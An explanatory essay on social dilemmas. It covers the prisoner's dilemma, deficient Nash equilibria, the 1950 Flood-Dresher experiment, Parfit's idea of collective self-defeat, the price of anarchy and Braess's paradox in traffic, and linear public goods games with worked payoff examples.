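# Social dilemmas: how individual incentives lead a group to an outcome none of its members wants

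## Games, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person makes a sensible choice, given their own goals, but the result is worse for all of them than another result they could have reached together. Common examples are fishing fleets that deplete the stocks they depend on and rival states that arm against each other and end up poorer and no safer. Economists, political scientists, biologists and philosophers study these situations, and some conclude that a group, or even a whole society, can keep failing to achieve goals that every member holds, though no member is at fault. Whether they are right depends partly on what "sensible" and "worse for all" mean. Game theorists have defined both exactly, using a fairly small set of tools.

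Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944. Each player, who may be a person or an organisation, has a set of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do at every point where the player might have to act. If everybody chooses once, at the same moment, a strategy is just one of the available choices. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome by everything the player cares about, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. Often only the order counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a player who ranks three outcomes, a ranking that 7,326, 12.6 and minus one million describe just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

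### Why both players defect

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, with two players and two choices each. In the usual story, the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can bring only a minor charge. Both prisoners would benefit if both stayed silent, but each is tempted to confess. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting".

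The prisoners, Row and Column, are named for their places in the table below. Row's payoff comes first in each cell. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5, the best payoff, and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The table is symmetrical, so defecting is dominant for Column too. Both players defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

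Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Row alone switches from defecting to cooperating, Row's payoff drops from 1 to 0, and the same is true for Column. The other three cells are not equilibria. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by defecting. A game can have an equilibrium even when no player has a dominant strategy. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have two equilibria, both keeping left and both keeping right, but neither driver has a choice that is best regardless of what the other does.

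An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. An outcome is Pareto-dominated if there is another feasible outcome that every player prefers. Economists often use a looser test, which requires only that the alternative be better for someone and worse for nobody. Mutual defection is Pareto-dominated by either test, because both players prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they get from mutual defection. It is the only dominated outcome in the table. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and would get less in any other outcome. A Pareto-dominated Nash equilibrium is called a deficient equilibrium, and a social dilemma is a situation in which individually sensible choices lead to one.

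Each prisoner does better by confessing even if the two can meet beforehand and trust each other's promise to stay silent. If Row is certain that Column will keep the promise, Row gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk because nothing enforces them. Letting Column see Row's choice first doesn't help either. Column would confess whatever Row did, getting 5 rather than 3 if Row stayed silent and 1 rather than 0 if Row confessed. Row, expecting this, would get 0 from silence and 1 from confessing, and so confesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that in the original game each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and needs no view about whether the other is rational. Enforceable contracts and repeated meetings can change the result because they alter the game.

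Whatever the exact numbers, a game with this layout is a prisoner's dilemma if the lone defector does best, mutual cooperation comes next, mutual defection third, and the lone cooperator does worst. The encyclopedia entry gives a more everyday example. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, each would prefer the other's, and each can hand over their cap or keep it. Say each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Then keeping your cap and also getting the other is worth 4, swapping is worth 3, both keeping their caps is worth 1, and giving yours away for nothing is worth 0. So an ordinary trade has the same structure as the prisoners' problem when nothing makes the two sides deliver.

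The sizes of the payoffs, as well as their order, can matter when the game is repeated. Many writers then require that players get more by cooperating every time than by taking turns exploiting each other. The table above meets this condition, since taking turns would average 2.5 a round and steady cooperation would give each player 3. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the order of the payoffs would be the same, but taking turns would average 3.5 and beat steady cooperation.

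### What the payoffs stand for

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't require selfish players, though the prisoners in the story care only about their own sentences and many readers have taken the game as a lesson about selfishness. The argument depends only on how each player ranks the four possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's game theory entry gives an example with two saints. Mother Teresa wants to feed the children of Calcutta, and a Mother Juanita wants to feed the children of Bogota. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Suppose the money goes to the cities they name. Teresa does best for her children by naming Calcutta whether Juanita names Calcutta or Bogota, because Calcutta gets the largest donation in the first case and would otherwise get nothing in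 the second. Juanita reasons the same way about Bogota. Each saint therefore names her own city, the agency gives its smallest donation, and both groups of children eat less than if each saint had named the other's city.

Asking players in a prisoner's dilemma to care more about each other changes the game instead of solving it. Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars, and each player values a dollar for the other exactly as much as a dollar of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to each player, either lopsided outcome 5, and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is the dominant strategy. With these payoffs, the players were never in a prisoner's dilemma. The encyclopedia calls bringing in extra concern after fixing the payoffs "changing the subject", because a correct table would have included that concern from the start.

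The dilemma may persist even when players care moderately about each other. Suppose each values the other's dollar at 20 cents. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 3.60; against a defector, defecting is worth 1.20 and cooperating 1. Defecting is still dominant, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to the mutual defection that results. With these payoffs, defecting stops being dominant only when a player values the other's dollar at a quarter of their own or more, and cooperating becomes dominant only above two thirds.

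Concern for others can even create a dilemma where selfish people would have had none. The philosopher Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, gives an example in which two people can each take or yield (the labels are added here for clarity). If both take, each gets $20. If both yield, each gets $19. If one takes and the other yields, the taker gets $40 and the other gets nothing. Two selfish people both take, and do well. Now let each give a weight of 0.45 to their own money and 0.55 to the other's:

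- Against someone who takes, yielding is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22, and taking is worth 20.
- Against someone who yields, yielding is worth 19, and taking is worth 0.45 × 40 = 18.

Yielding is the dominant choice for both generous people, so they end up with $19 each, which both rank below $20 each even when their generosity is taken into account. With weights of exactly one half, the two would agree on how to rank all the outcomes, and no prisoner's dilemma could arise between them, although they might still fail to coordinate. Tilley doubts that many real people have exactly that mixture of motives, and expects plenty of real prisoner's dilemmas.

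If payoffs already include every motive, then a player who cooperates in what looks like a one-off prisoner's dilemma was not really in one. The economist Ken Binmore thinks this is true by definition, because saying that Row's payoff from defecting is higher just means that Row would choose to defect. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts the conclusion but not Binmore's reason for it. Players choose only their own strategy and never choose among all four outcomes, so their choices in the game cannot determine how they rank those outcomes. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, argues similarly that preferences are a person's overall comparative judgments of outcomes, which help to explain choices but cannot be defined by behaviour. For instance, Row prefers that Column cooperate but has no way to act on that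 preference in the game.

The dispute bears on what makes the game a dilemma. Both players would rather have 3 each than 1 each, but neither can act on that preference alone. If payoffs recorded only what players choose within the game, nobody could say that mutual defection was worse for them. Claims that an outcome is bad for everyone therefore need evidence about what people value as well as what they do.

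That evidence is hard to get because an observer usually sees money or prison terms and has to infer the payoffs. Some theorists model the difference between material outcomes and payoffs. In *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) let each player choose whether to judge outcomes by material gain or by a moral principle such as empathy, then look for Nash equilibria of the enlarged game. Their players cooperate more often when the stakes are high and less often when the temptation to defect is high. Someone who cooperates in a laboratory game played for money may be playing a game of this sort, and if so, their cooperation is not a counterexample to the reasoning about the table.

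### Games in which nobody can share a loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, no outcome is worse for both players than another, because one can do better only if the other does worse. For example, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while a hunter waits at one of them. An escape gives the fugitive 1 and the hunter 0, and a capture reverses these payoffs. Whichever bridges they choose, the payoffs add up to 1. An outcome that was worse for both players than another would have a smaller total, so no outcome is Pareto-dominated.

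In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' combined payoff is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Row and Column are partly opponents, since each would like to exploit the other, but they share an interest in avoiding the bottom right-hand cell, where neither cooperates. A social dilemma needs some shared interest like this, because without it the players could not all end up worse off than they might have been.

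### The experiment of 1950

The game is slightly older than the story about prisoners, which Albert Tucker, a mathematician and Nash's teacher, made up to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005), who obtained the handout for the talk from Tucker, dates it to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". Writers often credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma" too, as did earlier versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the game. The entry's October 2025 revision traces the first printed use of the name to a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Raiffa had worked on the game at about the same time as the people usually credited with discovering it, and thought economists had probably known for years that dominant strategies could lead to a bad joint result.

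The discoverers were Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. They wanted to know whether real people settle into Nash equilibria. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) presents the work as a test of game theory outside constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the same game a hundred times in a row.

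*On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) gives the payoffs, which were in pennies and favoured Column. Mutual cooperation paid Row half a penny and Column a penny. Mutual defection paid Row nothing and Column half a penny. A lone defector won a penny as Row or two as Column, and a lone cooperator lost a penny. Defecting was the dominant strategy for both. Over the hundred rounds, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents if both had always defected. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar. Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents.

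*The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford student project, reports that Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times. Together with the earnings, those counts imply that both players cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14. Row, annoyed at getting the smaller share, defected every so often. Column, who wrote "The stinker" in the log, retaliated in the next round. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Row defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

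Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people tend to play Nash equilibria. Nash disagreed, in a comment printed with their results. Nash wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game, in which a strategy can include reactions to what the other player has done. Strictly, steady defection is still the only equilibrium of that long game if both players know when it ends. But if the end is uncertain, it is also an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and to defect from then on. Nash thought that people facing a hundred rounds would behave roughly as if there were no fixed end. Nash was surprised, though, by how much money the two players had failed to win, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational." Nash suggested rotating the partners and hiding everyone's choices until the end, so that no round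 could influence the next, and expected quite different results. Flood and Dresher thanked Nash but kept their interpretation. Nash had the better argument on this point, because one pair of colleagues who could punish each other ninety-nine times tell us little about what people do when they meet only once.

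## What it means for an outcome to go against everyone's goals

Flood and Dresher's two players both earned less than steady cooperation would have paid them. People often call a result "bad for everyone" on weaker grounds than that. They may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The total is lower than it could be. Another feasible outcome has a higher sum of payoffs.
2. Most people lose. A majority would prefer one particular alternative.
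3. Everyone loses. Every participant ranks the outcome below the same feasible alternative.
4. Everyone regrets the game. Every participant would rather it had never begun.

From here on, an outcome goes against everyone's goals only if it is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another feasible outcome would be better for everyone. An outcome is feasible if some combination of the participants' choices would bring it about, even if nobody has a reason to make the choice it requires of them. Mutual silence is feasible for the two prisoners, although neither will stay silent.

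An outcome can lower a group's total payoff without making every member worse off. Suppose a factory saves $100,000 a year by releasing waste into a river, and the waste costs a fishery downstream $300,000. Economists call this damage an externality, meaning an effect of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser. With a clean river, the two businesses together would be $200,000 better off, but the factory would be worse off. If the fishery can pay the factory $200,000 to stop, however, each business would be $100,000 better off than it is now. A lower total is therefore a loss for everyone when those who would gain from a change can compensate those who would lose. Calculating a total also requires a common unit, such as dollars or minutes, because payoffs that only rank outcomes can't be meaningfully added.

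Many researchers nevertheless define social dilemmas by the group's total payoff. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026), which simulates companies and investors under climate risk, calls a game a social dilemma if the total at equilibrium is lower than the best possible total and each player is sometimes tempted to defect. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models two animals that can each stay by a known source of food or explore for a richer one. Often both stay or both explore, even when their joint reward would be higher if one stayed and the other explored. The paper calls this a social dilemma too, but the animal that stays and the one that explores may not do equally well, so a higher joint reward doesn't guarantee that both gain.

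Saying that most people are worse off is also a weaker claim than saying that everyone is. Suppose three people get 10, 1 and 1, and could have had 3 each. Two of them would prefer the equal split and the third would not, but the total is higher in the outcome that most of them dislike. If the three instead have 2 each and could have had 10, 1 and 1, the total is lower than it could be, but most of them prefer what they have. Many real cases resemble one of these, because somebody profits from the arrangement that the rest complain about.

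An outcome goes against everyone's goals only if a single alternative would be better for all of them. Two children who split a cake equally would each like a bigger slice, but no way of cutting it gives both of them more.

An outcome can be worse for everyone than an available alternative and still be better than not playing. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, mutual defection paid each player 1 and mutual cooperation paid each 3. If staying out would have paid 0, both players are glad they played, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. If every payoff in the table were 2 lower, the players would have the same incentives and both would still defect, but each would get minus 1 and would rather have stayed out. The claim that a competition left all its entrants worse off than before it started therefore needs evidence about how they were doing beforehand, as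 well as evidence that they could all have done better.

### Parfit's definition

Philosophers came to a similar idea by asking whether a theory of how to act can defeat its own aims. The self-interest theory, for example, gives each person the aim of making their own life go as well as possible. A person successfully follows a theory by doing whichever available act best achieves the aims it gives them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if all the members of a group successfully follow it, each member's aims will be achieved less well than if none of them had. "Directly" means that the acts themselves cause this result. A theory can also defeat its aims indirectly, as when people who always pursue their own interests never make close friends.

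In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner follows the self-interest theory only if he confesses, but when both confess, each serves a longer sentence than if neither had confessed.

Parfit included the word "certain" because of a case in which two people share an aim and each chooses among three acts. They get the best result if one does the second act and the other does the third, the second-best if both do the second, and the third-best if both do the first. Every other combination is bad. When both do the first act, each is following the theory that they should make the outcome as good as possible, because either would have made things worse by switching alone. When both do the second, neither is following the theory, because either could have produced the best result by switching to the third. So two people who follow the theory may do worse than two who don't, though they could also have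 followed it by reaching the best result. Parfit's only objection to the theory here is that it doesn't direct them towards that result.

Game theorists would describe the same cases in terms of equilibria. If the payoffs record how well each person's aims are achieved, people who all successfully follow the theory are in a Nash equilibrium, since none of them could do better by changing only their own act. Parfit's definition fits the prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is deficient. It leaves out a group that settles on a deficient equilibrium when a better one exists, like the two people who both do the first act. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) adds the term "possibly directly self-defeating" for theories that people can all follow even though they would have achieved their aims better by acting in some other way. A deficient equilibrium corresponds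 to this broader notion.

Many philosophers treat self-defeat as a reason to reject a theory. Parfit thought it a serious objection to a moral theory. He argued that ordinary morality needs revising, using a case of two parents who can each help the other's child more than their own. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, replies that morality is sometimes self-defeating too. Fullhart goes further, arguing that self-defeat is no objection to any theory. Fullhart imagines someone who proposes a plan for a commune, hears that everyone would do far better under a rival plan, and agrees, because the proposal was only about what each member ought to do. This reply is consistent, though it sounds evasive, because a theory can give each person correct advice, taking the others' acts as they are, without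 giving the group good advice. So a deficient equilibrium doesn't show that any member of the group reasoned badly.

### Outsiders, opponents and surprises

"Everyone" means everyone in some group, as Parfit points out, and the choice of group matters. When two guilty prisoners both confess, the result is worse for both of them, but the public may be pleased. When two firms undercut each other's prices, both lose profits while their customers gain. If the firms agree to keep prices high instead, the outcome suits them but harms outsiders. To judge whether an outcome goes against the goals of a whole society, one has to consider everyone in it.

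Plain conflict is different again, because whatever one side gains the other loses. But fighting usually causes losses of its own, and both sides can share them. Suppose two people dispute $100,000 and each has an even chance of winning in court, at a cost of $20,000 each. Each can expect $30,000 on average from a trial and would get $50,000 from splitting the money, so both should prefer to split. After a trial, the winner has $80,000 and is glad to have fought, so the claim that both lose holds only for what they could expect beforehand. Parfit allows for such cases with his "Risky Dilemma", in which people who each improve their own prospects worsen everyone's.

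People may also bring about a result that none of them wants because they misjudged one another. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "counterfinality" for cases in which each person acts as if the others' behaviour were fixed, all of them act, and the result surprises everyone. Pig farmers, for example, see a high price and each breeds more pigs, expecting the other farmers to carry on as before. All the herds grow and the price collapses. A farmer who had foreseen this would have bred fewer pigs. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who knows exactly what the other will do still defects. Elster accepted that the two failures often look the same from outside, so an observer has to find out what the participants expected. Better forecasts would help the farmers and do nothing for the prisoners. (People can also be wrong about what others want, which is another mistake that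 information might correct.)

### How common deficient equilibria are

Deficient equilibria are normal where people choose by degrees, such as how much to spend or how hard to work. In *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, Dubey (1983; journal version 1986) proved a theorem to this effect for games with two or more players who choose from continuous ranges and whose payoffs change smoothly as the choices change. (Formally, the payoff functions have continuous second derivatives.) Nearly all such games have only finitely many equilibria, and in every equilibrium that is not Pareto-dominated, at least one player is at a corner of their range, such as its minimum or maximum. "Nearly all" means that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can turn any exception into a normal case, and a small enough change leaves a normal case normal.

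Dubey illustrates the theorem with two players who jointly pick a point in a square. In a version with numbers, Ann and Ben are placing a well in a field 10 metres square. Ann decides how far east it goes, Ben decides how far north, and each wants it as near as possible to a favourite spot. Ann's spot is 2 metres east and 8 north, and Ben's is 8 east and 2 north. Whatever the other does, Ann chooses 2 metres east and Ben chooses 2 metres north, so the well ends up 6 metres from both favourite spots. The middle of the field would have been about 4.2 metres from each.

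The same example shows why the result is so general. If Ann moves the well ten centimetres east, it gets less than a millimetre further from her spot and ten centimetres nearer to Ben's. At an equilibrium like this one, each player has already adjusted their own choice until a small change makes almost no difference to them, but that change usually still matters to the others. If both players make a small change that helps the other, each loses almost nothing by their own move and gains much more from the other's. When the equilibrium is inside the range of possible choices, such an improvement is unavailable only by coincidence, for instance if Ann's and Ben's spots are equally far north.

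The real exceptions occur at corners. Suppose both favourite spots lie beyond the western fence. Ann puts the well against the fence, where Ben also wants it, and Ben chooses the distance north he likes best. No other place in the field would be better for Ben, so the two can't both do better, and this stays true if their wishes change slightly. In games with a fixed list of options, choosing one definite option counts as being at a corner, which is why two drivers who both keep left can be in an equilibrium that no other outcome would improve on.

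In 1998, Joel Cohen studied games with fixed lists of options and independent random payoffs. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) presents Cohen's formula for the probability that an equilibrium in which no player randomises is not Pareto-dominated. With two players and two options each, one such equilibrium in nine is dominated. That share rises towards about 40 per cent as the two players' lists grow. For any fixed number of players, it stays below about 63 per cent as the lists grow very long. If players are added while the lists stay the same length, dominated equilibria eventually become rare, because an alternative has to suit every player, and in a random game it seldom does.

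These percentages are a baseline rather than an estimate for real life, where payoffs are not random. The pattern of payoffs matters a great deal. In one of Taylor's comparisons, two-player zero-sum games have no deficient equilibria, but 81 per cent of equilibria are deficient when the two players always get the same payoff as each other and each has ten options. The players easily get stuck at a result that neither can improve by changing only their own choice, even though a better result exists. Parfit's impression was that real two-person dilemmas are rare, since two people can usually influence each other's later choices, and that dilemmas among many people are extremely common, since one person among thousands hardly influences the rest.

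If deficient equilibria are this common, we learn little from finding that a group is in one, and it is more useful to ask how much its members lose. Neighbours who could all save a minute a year by coordinating better are failing by their own standards, but hardly anyone would call for new institutions to fix it.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists and economists often measure the loss with the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. When a lower total is better, as with minutes of travel, they invert the ratio so that it is never below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 2, so the price of anarchy is 3.

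Road traffic is the standard application. Each driver picks the quickest route and ignores the delay their car causes other drivers. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) explains that if the delay on every road is linear in traffic (a fixed time plus a fixed amount per car), the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Drivers who choose their own routes then spend at most a third more total time on the road than they would under the best central plan, whatever the shape of the network. The bound is higher when delay rises more steeply with traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, gives limits that work out to about 1.63 for delays that grow with the square of traffic and 1.90 for delays that grow with the cube.

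### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers go from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take N/100 minutes, where N is the number of drivers on that road. The roads from Start to B and from A to End each take 45 minutes, regardless of traffic. Half the drivers go each way, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

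Now somebody builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver at A can take the 45-minute road to End, or cross to B and take the road from there, which takes at most 40 minutes even if all 4,000 drivers use it. Likewise, getting from Start to B takes 45 minutes on the direct road and at most 40 through A. The route from Start through A and B to End is therefore best for each driver whatever the others do. All 4,000 take it, and each trip now lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes alone would need 85.

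This is a prisoner's dilemma with 4,000 players. Drivers could still follow the old pattern, since nobody has to use the link, and all of them would prefer it. But the old pattern doesn't last, because when every trip takes 65 minutes, any driver could cut theirs to about 40 by crossing the link alone. With the link open, the price of anarchy is about 1.24. If the two fixed roads took 40 minutes instead of 45, opening the link would lengthen trips from 60 minutes to 80, and the ratio would be exactly 4/3, the highest possible with linear delays.

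The harm depends on how many people drive. In this example, the link shortens everyone's trip from 55 minutes to 40 when there are 2,000 drivers. It does harm when there are between 3,000 and 9,000, and beyond 9,000 nobody has a reason to use it. *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) credits Pas and Principio with showing this dependence in 1997. It also mentions that Murchland reported an apparent real example of the harm as early as 1970. Unlike the model, real traffic changes through the day and may never settle into an equilibrium, as *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) acknowledges.

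### Measurements on real roads

On England's main roads, drivers seem to lose very little time by choosing their own routes. Roocroft, Punzo and Ramli (2025), in *System optimal routing and distribution of benefits on national road networks*, used a year of data, ending in August 2019, from roadside sensors at about 7,000 sites. They estimated how many drivers travel between each pair of junctions and how quickly each road slows as it fills. They then computed the equilibrium traffic pattern and the pattern with the lowest total travel time. For weekday mornings, the total was 87,797 hours at equilibrium and 87,662 hours under the best routing, a saving of about 0.15 per cent. The savings for the middle of the day and the evening were slightly smaller.

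They suggest several reasons. Long journeys take a long time even on empty roads, which makes any saving look small in proportion. Drivers on main roads have few alternative routes. The figures also average traffic over periods of four to six hours, which hides the worst congestion. The model's totals for travel time were 5 to 11 per cent below the observed ones, a much bigger discrepancy than the gap it was used to measure. Both patterns come from the same model, so some of that error probably cancels out.

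Earlier studies found larger losses. Roocroft and colleagues list ratios of 1.11 to 1.22 for commuters in Singapore and, from a study that used hypothetical travel demand, 1.24 to 1.30 for Boston, New York and London. In eastern Massachusetts the ratio averaged 1.5 over a month and reached 2.3. The ratio can exceed 4/3 because real delays are not linear. In a formula that traffic engineers commonly use, they grow with the fourth power of traffic. The studies' methods differ so much that the ratios are little evidence of which country's drivers lose most, but the spread suggests that the loss depends heavily on the network and the time of day.

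All these studies also take people's trips as given and examine only their routes. Parfit mentions commuters who each get to work faster by car, although all would get there faster if they all took the bus. A city could route its cars perfectly and still have that problem.

### What a ratio of totals leaves out

The price of anarchy depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the players' choice unchanged, but it raises the best total to 26 and the equilibrium total to 22, so the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.18. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, point out that shifting or rescaling costs can change the ratio without changing the equilibrium or the best outcome, and they propose a version of the measure that avoids this problem. Minutes have a natural zero, but the ratio still depends on which minutes are counted.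 The English figure would be higher if it compared only congestion delays and left out the time the same journeys would take on empty roads.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't show that everyone loses. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes a network in which long-distance drivers can use a link that takes them onto a road full of local traffic. Some of them do, and the resulting queue delays each local driver by 15 minutes. If the authorities close the link, the local drivers save the 15 minutes and the long-distance drivers still need an hour, as before. Total travel time falls, but only the local drivers are better off.

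Even Braess's network has this feature if a planner aims for the lowest possible total travel time. The planner would keep the link open and send 500 of the 4,000 drivers across it. Those 500 would need 45 minutes each and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, an average of about 64.7. All of them would arrive sooner than in the 80-minute equilibrium, but the 3,500 would take two and a half minutes longer than they did before the link existed.

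## Public goods and free riding

Braess's drivers lose time because each of them slows the others down. In many other dilemmas, a group goes without something its members want because each would rather let the others pay for it. Street lighting, flood defences and clean air benefit everyone in a town, including those who contributed nothing. Economists call these public goods. In the pure case, nobody can stop a non-payer from using the good, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. A free rider is someone who enjoys the good and lets others pay for it.

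### The linear public goods game

Most research on free riding uses a game with a common pot. Four players start with 20 tokens each, which they can later exchange for money, and each decides in private how many to put in. The experimenter multiplies the contents of the pot by 1.6 and shares the result equally among all four, whatever each of them put in. Players also keep any tokens they held back. If everyone gives either all 20 tokens or none, these are some of the possible results:

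- If all four give, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player ends with 32.
- If nobody gives, each player ends with 20.
- If three give, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24. The free rider still has the original 20 and ends with 44.
- If only one gives, the pot grows from 20 to 32 and each player receives 8. The lone giver ends with 8 and the others with 28.

Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. This is true whatever the others do, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy. If all four players follow it, each ends with 20, but each would have had 32 if everyone had given all their tokens.

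The same reasoning works for any number of players, *n*, and any multiplier, *m*. Each contributed token pays every player *m*/*n*, which experimenters call the marginal per capita return (here, "the return"). A player does better by keeping a token if the return is below 1, which means that *m* is less than *n*. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with *m* times what they started with, so they all gain if *m* is more than 1. The game is therefore a social dilemma when *m* is between 1 and *n*. If *m* is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total earnings, and if it is above *n*, players earn more by contributing whatever the others do. The price of anarchy in this game equals the multiplier, here 1.6.

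The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma gives a lower limit of 2, when it should be 1. It gets this figure by subtracting the players' original tokens from what they earn when everyone gives, even though they have already handed those tokens over.

### Reading a graph of the payoffs

Theorists often draw a many-player dilemma as two lines on a graph. The horizontal axis counts how many of the other players give, and the vertical axis measures one player's payoff. One line is for keeping and the other for giving. In the four-player game, the lines pass through these points:

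| Others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from keeping** | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| **Payoff from giving** | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

A player who switches from keeping to giving moves straight down from the upper line to the lower one and loses 12. Each player gets 32 when everybody gives (the right end of the lower line), compared with 20 when nobody does (the left end of the upper line).

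Such a graph is easy to misread when the group is small, because members of the same group can be at different points on the horizontal axis. Suppose two of the four players give. Each giver sees one other person giving and gets 16, while each keeper sees two and gets 36. Each keeper gets 20 more than each giver, but a giver who had kept instead would have gotten only 12 more. In a very large group, these two differences are almost the same.

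In 1992 Per Molander proposed three conditions for a many-person prisoner's dilemma:

1. The payoffs from cooperating and from defecting both rise as more people cooperate.
2. Defecting pays more than cooperating, however many others cooperate.
3. The group's total payoff rises with every additional cooperator.

On the graph, the first condition means that both lines slope upwards, and the second means that the line for defecting is always higher. The third concerns the group's average payoff, which rises from 20 with no givers through 23, 26 and 29 to 32 with four. In the linear game, the first condition holds for any positive multiplier, the second if the multiplier is less than the number of players, and the third if it is more than 1. Without the third condition, the group might lose nothing when everyone defects. With a multiplier of 0.5, for example, the first two conditions hold, but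 four givers would end with 10 each and four keepers with 20.

For real public goods, the payoff lines for contributing and free riding are seldom straight and parallel. The tenth lamp in a street usually adds less than the first, so the benefit of one more contribution falls as others contribute more, while its cost stays the same. According to the encyclopedia entry, Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks conclude that the temptation to free ride grows with the number of people who already cooperate. The gap between the lines then widens to the right.

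Other goods, such as a bridge, are useless until enough people have paid. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, describes a 1986 test by Robyn Dawes and colleagues. Seven people each had $5 to give or keep, and if at least three gave, all seven received $10. Someone who gave when exactly two others did ended with $10 instead of $5. If fewer than two others gave, the gift was wasted. If more than two did, the group received the money anyway, so a person ended with $15 by keeping the $5 and $10 by giving it. Neither choice was therefore dominant. The game has an equilibrium in which nobody gives, which is deficient because everyone would end with more if three people gave. It also has equilibria in which exactly three people give, and these are not deficient.

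In that experiment, 51 per cent of people gave, compared with 64 per cent when the group needed five givers. People might have kept their money because they feared wasting it or hoped to profit from others' gifts, so the researchers removed each motive in turn. When they promised refunds if too few people gave, 61 and 65 per cent gave. When they instead made sure that people who kept their money could end with no more than $10, 86 and 93 per cent gave. The hope of a free ride seems to have held people back much more than the fear of waste.

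### Olson's claim about large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are bad at providing public goods, concluding that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest" (quoted in Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, *Public good provision by large groups*, 2019). Olson thought this applied even to unselfish people, and wrote that someone who tried to hold back a flood with a pail would probably seem more like a crank than a saint.

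The claim combines two effects of group size. First, each member of a larger group may get a smaller share of the benefit. With a multiplier of 1.6, a member gets back 0.4 of each token they give in a group of four and 0.016 in a group of a hundred, so the net cost of giving 20 tokens rises from 12 to 19.68. Second, each member's choice becomes harder to notice. A person who keeps 20 tokens lowers the average contribution by 5 in a group of four and by 0.2 in a group of a hundred. In the larger group, the others may not realise that anybody has defected, and are less likely to find out who did.

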